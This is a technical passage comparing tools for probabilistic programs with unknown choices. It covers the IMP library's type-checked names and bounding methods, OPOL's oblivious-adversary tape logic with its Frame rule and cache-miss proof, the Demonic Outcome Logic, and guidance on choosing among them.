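### IMP: names that the compiler checks

IMP is a Haskell library of about 1,200 lines. Before a Haskell program runs, the compiler works out a type for every part of it, and IMP includes the names of the unknown choices in the type. For instance, the type of the Ellsberg urn program shows that the program returns a ball and uses one unknown choice called "split".

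When one step follows another, the compiler merges their lists of names. If a name occurs in both lists, compilation fails with the error "Duplicate Knightian name". Branches of an if-then-else may share a name, and when a program calls the same routine twice, a tag renames the routine's names. The compiler also rejects any attempt to compute a single exact distribution for a program that still contains unknown choices. None of this slows the program down, because the names in the types disappear after compilation.

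IMP also translates programs into decision diagrams, in which known and unknown coins become the same kind of node. To find the probability of a result, IMP works up from the terminal nodes. At each node it multiplies each branch's value by its weight and adds the two products. The weights are p and 1 − p for a known coin, and a and 1 − a for an unknown coin, where a stays free until somebody asks for a bound. If a name occurs again in another branch, IMP reuses the existing variable.

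For the earlier one-name and two-name programs that return red, green or blue, the diagrams give these probabilities:

```
            one name          two names
red         a                 ½a + ½b
green       ½(1 − a)          ½(1 − a)
blue        ½(1 − a)          ½(1 − b)
```

If all weights but one stay fixed, each formula is a straight-line function of the remaining weight, so its largest and smallest values occur when every unknown weight is 0 or 1. IMP can therefore fix the unknown weights before it starts adding. It never has to swap a maximum with a sum, so it can put the variables in any order.

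### Three ways to compute a bound in IMP

Enumeration tries all 2ᵏ settings of k unknown binary choices and keeps the smallest and largest results. These bounds are exact, but each extra unknown doubles the work.

Gradient search starts with every unknown weight at ½ and repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that improves the result. IMP finds that direction by pairing each number in the calculation with its rate of change. The rest of the code stays the same.

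The search can get stuck. Suppose a program returns whether two unknown bits match, which has probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). At a = b = ½, changing either weight alone makes no difference, so the search stays at ½, although the true range is 0 to 1. Liell-Cock and Staton mention random restarts as a standard remedy, but even then the smallest value found may be above the true minimum. Their reported worst expected score of 4.5 for a robot that can step backwards also looks wrong, because the probabilities and scores in their program allow only values between −2.5 and 3.52.

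Interval arithmetic gives a guarantee in a single pass, though often a loose one. It replaces both weights of every unknown coin with the interval [0, 1] and then adds and multiplies intervals. For the one-name program, take the earlier bet that pays 0 on red, 10 on green and −10 on blue, whose expected value is exactly 0. The interval method computes the probabilities of green and blue separately and gets [0, ½] for each:

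```
10 · [0, ½]  −  10 · [0, ½]   =   [0, 5] + [−5, 0]   =   [−5, 5]
```

The lower end combines a green probability of 0 with a blue probability of ½, which no single value of a allows. The resulting range is correct for the two-name program, so the method in effect gives each branch its own unknown.

The bounds can also be loose for a single probability, because the method does not record that a coin's two weights add up to 1. If an event has probability 0.3 when a is false and 0.4 when a is true, interval arithmetic gives [0, 1]·0.3 + [0, 1]·0.4 = [0, 0.7] instead of [0.3, 0.4].

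To compare running times, Liell-Cock and Staton extended the Ellsberg urn to N colours. One colour has probability 1/N, and a chain of N − 2 unknown coins divides the rest of the probability among the others. Each coin decides whether the ball has the next colour or a later one. They bounded the probability of the last colour for N from 2 to 15. The diagram grows linearly with N, but enumeration at N = 15 needs 2¹³ = 8,192 passes through it. The interval method needs one pass and is exact for this event because only one path leads to the last colour.

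Gradient search needs a fixed number of passes, but it stayed accurate only up to N = 9, probably because the last colour requires every coin to come up "later". At N = 10, with all weights at ½, changing one weight alters the probability at a rate of only 0.9/2⁷, or about 0.007, so each step of the search barely changes the weights.

No method can be fast, exact and fully general unless some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are false. Cho and colleagues explain that finding the best fixed decisions would remain NP-hard even if exact probabilities for a given plan took no time to compute. Their pruning method could still let IMP avoid trying every setting in many practical cases, since IMP's unknowns are also fixed decisions.

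### An adversary who cannot see the coins

Some randomised algorithms work only against an oblivious adversary, an opponent that cannot see the random results. OPOL represents the choices of this adversary as an infinite tape, which the adversary fills in before the run, knowing the program. Each time the program reaches a nondeterministic choice, it reads the next entry. If it tosses a fair coin x and then reads a bit y, the two match with probability ½, because y was fixed before the toss.

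A tape can still reveal a coin indirectly:

```
x ← coin
if x = 0 then y ← next entry
z ← next entry
```

Suppose the tape begins 1, 0. If x is 1, the program skips y, and z reads the first entry, 1. If x is 0, y uses up the first entry, and z reads the second, 0. So z always equals x, although the adversary never saw the coin. This is the third program in the opening table.

OPOL therefore labels each random result as private or leaked. A result is private if it is independent of the number of entries read so far. The logic's central rule, Frame, concerns statements of the form {φ} C {ψ}, which mean that if φ describes the situation before command C, then ψ describes it afterwards, whatever is on the tape.

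```
from        {φ} C {ψ}
conclude    {φ ∗ θ} C {ψ ∗ θ}      if any randomness in θ is private
```

The symbol ∗ means that the two descriptions concern different variables and are statistically independent. If θ is "x is a private fair coin" and C reads y from the tape, the rule shows that x is still a fair coin and independent of y.

Chen and colleagues apply the rule to a computer's cache that can hold one of two memory pages:

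```
c ← coin
repeat n times:
    r ← next entry                     the page requested
    if r ≠ c then c ← coin             a miss: refill the cache at random
```

They prove that all n requests miss with probability exactly 1/2ⁿ. The proof tracks two cases. In the first, every request so far has missed and c is a private fair coin. In the second, at least one request has hit. In the first case, the next request is independent of c by Frame, so it misses with probability ½. After a miss, the program tosses a new private coin and the first case applies again. After a hit, the second case applies from then on. The probability of the first case therefore halves each round, and ten misses in a row have probability 1 in 1,024.

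An adversary who can see the cache would cause a miss in every round by requesting the missing page. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (Zilberstein, Kozen and colleagues, 2025) provides proof rules based on convex sets for this stronger adversary. If the adversary chooses the bit after the coin flip in the matching program, the rules can only establish that the two match or differ, which is always true. The Frame rule would be unsound here because the adversary can copy the coin.

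Their logic is still useful when a guarantee has to hold against an adversary who sees everything. For example, they prove that a protocol can simulate a fair coin using a coin whose bias an adversary keeps changing. Chen and colleagues show that an all-seeing adversary can produce anything a tape can, so bounds that hold for the adversary also hold for the tape.

OPOL can also show that a loop with no fixed limit on its number of rounds ends with probability 1. In one example, two candidates compete to become leader, and a counter x starts at 0. In each round the tape selects a candidate. If it selects Alice, she raises x by 1 with probability ½, and if it selects Bob, he lowers x by 1 with probability ½. Alice wins at 2 and Bob at −2. A scheduler that sees x can keep selecting whoever is behind, so nobody ever wins. A tape can still determine who wins, but the contest ends within any three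 rounds with probability at least ⅛, so the chance that it is still running after 3k rounds is at most (⅞)ᵏ.

A position on the tape works somewhat like a name in IMP, except that the path through the program determines the position. In the red, green and blue program, both branches read the same entry, so OPOL treats them as sharing one unknown. If the branches depend on two different urns, this leaves out possible results. The modeller can separate the branches by adding a dummy choice to one of them.

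### Choosing a tool

| What the unknown choices represent | Suitable tool |
|---|---|
| an opponent or controller that reacts to random results, in a program without loops | noDice, or Storm if a few variables describe the state |
| fixed facts that nobody knows, some of which affect several components | IMP |
| requests or schedules that cannot react to random results, possibly in unlimited loops | OPOL |
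| an opponent who sees everything, possibly in unlimited loops | Demonic Outcome Logic |

noDice and IMP compute bounds automatically, whereas the two logics require somebody to find a proof. Chen and colleagues checked OPOL's rules and examples in Lean, a proof assistant, but a user still has to find an invariant for each new loop.

noDice can also treat unknowns as fixed if the programmer moves all of them to the start, but Gürtler and Kaminski warn that this removes structure that keeps the diagrams small. Going the other way, IMP can represent a choice that reacts to chance by using a separate name for each history, and the number of names may then grow exponentially.

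None of these tools handles continuous outcomes together with unknown choices. IMP, noDice and OPOL cover only discrete distributions. The language Psi comes close, because it supports continuous distributions and allows inputs with unspecified fixed values. It returns a formula in those inputs, so the user still has to find the formula's maximum.

Loops remain difficult for the automatic tools. Storm can analyse loops in a finite model, but noDice and IMP need a fixed limit on repetitions. Torres-Ruiz and colleagues added exact inference for unbounded loops to Dice in 2024, and Gürtler and Kaminski hope to extend that work to unknown choices. An unbounded loop in IMP could also need infinitely many names.

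OPOL has no command for observing evidence and does not yet cover parallel programs. In 2025, Fan and colleagues published a logic for parallel programs with an oblivious scheduler. According to Chen and colleagues, this logic cannot prove that a loop ends with probability 1, and it protects a coin only until the action that depends on the coin is complete.
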